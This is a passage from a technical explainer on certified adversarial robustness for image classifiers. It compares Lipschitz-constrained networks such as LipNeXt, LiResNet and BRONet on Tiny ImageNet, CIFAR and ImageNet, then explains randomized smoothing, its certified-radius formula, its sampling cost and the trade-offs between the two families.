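| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
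| LiResNet | 83 million | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The LiResNet row, which comes from a rerun by Lai and colleagues in their own training setup, understates what that architecture can do. In 2023, Hu and colleagues reported 44.6% standard and 30.6% certified accuracy for a LiResNet with 49 million parameters, also without generated images. Compared with that result, the small LipNeXt is 1.4 points higher in certified accuracy and 2.1 points lower in standard accuracy. The large LipNeXt is 4.4 points higher in certified accuracy and 0.9 points higher in standard accuracy, but has five times as many parameters as that LiResNet.

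The large LipNeXt certifies 35.0% of the test images at 36/255, while the best interval-trained network reached 30.67% in the ℓ∞ setting, but these figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of perturbations. At 108/255, the ball nearly covers the whole ℓ∞ box, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 18.0%. This lower figure doesn't show that LipNeXt is weaker against ℓ∞ perturbations, because the ball also contains many images far outside the box.

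The same LipNeXt architecture also has results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At 36/255, the large network reached these figures:

| Dataset | Classes | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 77% |

From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the share of correct predictions that have a certificate falls by 9 points, while standard accuracy falls by almost 28. Most of the loss in certified accuracy therefore comes from misclassified images, as it did for networks trained with intervals. CIFAR-100 has fewer training images per class, which probably contributes to both drops.

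### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues described LiResNet, their 2023 network, as the first with a deterministic robustness guarantee on ImageNet. This can be true only of full-size images, because Gowal and colleagues had certified a network on downscaled ImageNet in 2018. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) then improved LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers near the output and extra training images from a generative model.

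The next table compares these networks on all 1,000 classes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson measured the training speeds on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards, or converted them to that setup. They trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Standard / certified, 36/255 | Standard / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
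| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| Improved LiResNet | 83 million | yes | – | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

(The LiResNet parameter count is from the original paper. The later comparison lists 51 million.)

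At a radius of 1, LipNeXt improves certified accuracy by 8.2 points over LiResNet and more than doubles standard accuracy. At 36/255, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson claim a 3-point improvement in certified accuracy over earlier work, but BRONet with generated images is within 0.5 points of the larger LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of its parameters. However, LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, and its standard accuracy is 4.7 points higher than BRONet's.

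Most of BRONet's gain over LiResNet comes from changes other than its orthogonal layers. Starting from a rerun of LiResNet with 35.3% certified accuracy, Lai and colleagues gained 1.3 points from a new loss that gives less weight to images whose margins are already large. A different pooling layer and the orthogonal layers each added 0.5 points.

LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. Its billion-parameter version takes less time per epoch than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, because BRONet computes its convolutions with complex numbers at high precision. LipNeXt needs only matrix products and shifts, which run reliably in a 16-bit format. LiResNet and BRONet were trained on ImageNet for 400 epochs. If the larger LipNeXt was too, its training would have taken about five days on the eight cards, compared with a day and a half for LiResNet.

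The number of classes still makes a large difference at this scale. On a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, the billion-parameter network reached 51.7% standard accuracy and 30.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. With all 1,000 classes, it reached 40.2% and 21.1%. Again, most of the drop in certified accuracy came from lower standard accuracy, while the certified share of correct predictions fell from 58% to 52%.

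### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing places no condition on the network's layers. It starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under this noise.

A small perturbation moves the centre of the noise only slightly, so it can change the outcome of the vote only slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into a tight ℓ2 guarantee. Let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent class and p₂ that of the runner-up. Then

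certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The derivation looks for the worst possible base classifier with these probabilities:

1. Only p₁ and p₂ are known, not which noisy images receive which label. The proof must therefore cover every arrangement.
2. For a perturbation of length r, the top class loses most if the noisy images with its label fill a half-space on the side the perturbation moves away from. Its probability then falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ).
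3. The runner-up gains most if its images fill a half-space on the opposite side. Its probability then rises from p₂ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ).
4. The prediction stays the same while the first number exceeds the second, which gives the formula.

The certified radius depends on the runner-up's probability p₂ as well as the top probability p₁. With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.4, the radius is 0.26 if p₂ is 0.1, but only 0.007 if p₂ is 0.39. Since the probabilities add up to 1, p₂ is at most 1 − p₁. Using this bound simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which needs no information about the other classes but gives a positive radius only if p₁ is above one half. With 1,000 classes, several similar ones may share the votes so that none reaches one half, and the simplified formula then gives no positive radius even if the top class is well ahead.

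### Samples and what they guarantee

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so a program estimates them by classifying many noisy copies and counting the labels. It replaces p₁ with a lower confidence bound and p₂ with an upper one, so that sampling error is unlikely to make the radius too large. According to Hu and colleagues, one certificate with an error rate of 0.1% takes 100,000 extra passes through the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson give a range of thousands to tens of thousands of passes.

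If the top class wins 90,000 of 100,000 votes and σ is 0.5, the confidence bound reduces the radius only from 0.64 to 0.63. Large radii need the most samples. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the largest radius that can be certified at this error rate is 2.46σ with 1,000 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. When all votes agree, the number of samples needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the error rate, so an error rate ten times lower takes only a third more samples. Hu and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that the number rises exponentially as the permitted error rate falls.

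The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, unlike those from bound propagation or Lipschitz constants. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. With an error rate of 0.1% per image, certifying all 50,000 validation images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. (Deterministic versions of smoothing exist for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, but Singla and colleagues note that they don't apply directly to ℓ2.)

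The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier on its own may still mislabel a perturbed image inside the certified radius.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. Later in 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised this to 56% by adding adversarial training, using a ResNet-50 (a standard residual network). Later methods went further by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

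Both figures use the ℓ2 norm, so they are comparable with those of Lipschitz networks. The smoothed ResNet-50 of 2019 certified more images at a radius of 0.5 than the largest LipNeXt did in 2026 at 36/255 (about 0.14), and a certificate at 0.5 also holds at the smaller radius. The computation that smoothing requires limits the precision of its results. Hu and colleagues note that studies of smoothing typically evaluate only 500 of the 50,000 validation images, which gives a figure like 56% a standard error of about 2 points.

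### Where each family pays

The main drawback of Lipschitz networks is their restricted design. Every layer needs a small and accurately known Lipschitz constant, which rules out parts that ordinary networks rely on. Self-attention, the central operation of Transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with operations that have one, their best Transformer certified 36.5% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 38.3% for LiResNet. The restriction also lowers standard accuracy. The largest LipNeXt labels 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers had already reached 83.9% in 2018.

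More parameters recover some of this accuracy, but larger networks take more compute to train. On the 400-class subset, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers gave no improvement. Size alone may not be enough on smaller datasets. On CIFAR, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that making their networks still larger raised standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until they added generated images to the training data.

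After training, a Lipschitz certificate takes almost no computation beyond the prediction itself, and the same forward pass gives each image its own certified radius. A verifier based on bound propagation needs ε in advance and may have to run a long search on a difficult image.

Randomized smoothing, by contrast, works with any base classifier that classifies well under noise, whatever its architecture, but it needs heavy computation for every image. At 100,000 forward passes per image, certifying the whole ImageNet validation set would take 5 billion passes, about ten times as many as training a network on ImageNet for 400 epochs. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of classes, because the program only counts predicted labels. Even a prediction without a certificate requires a vote over noisy copies of the image.
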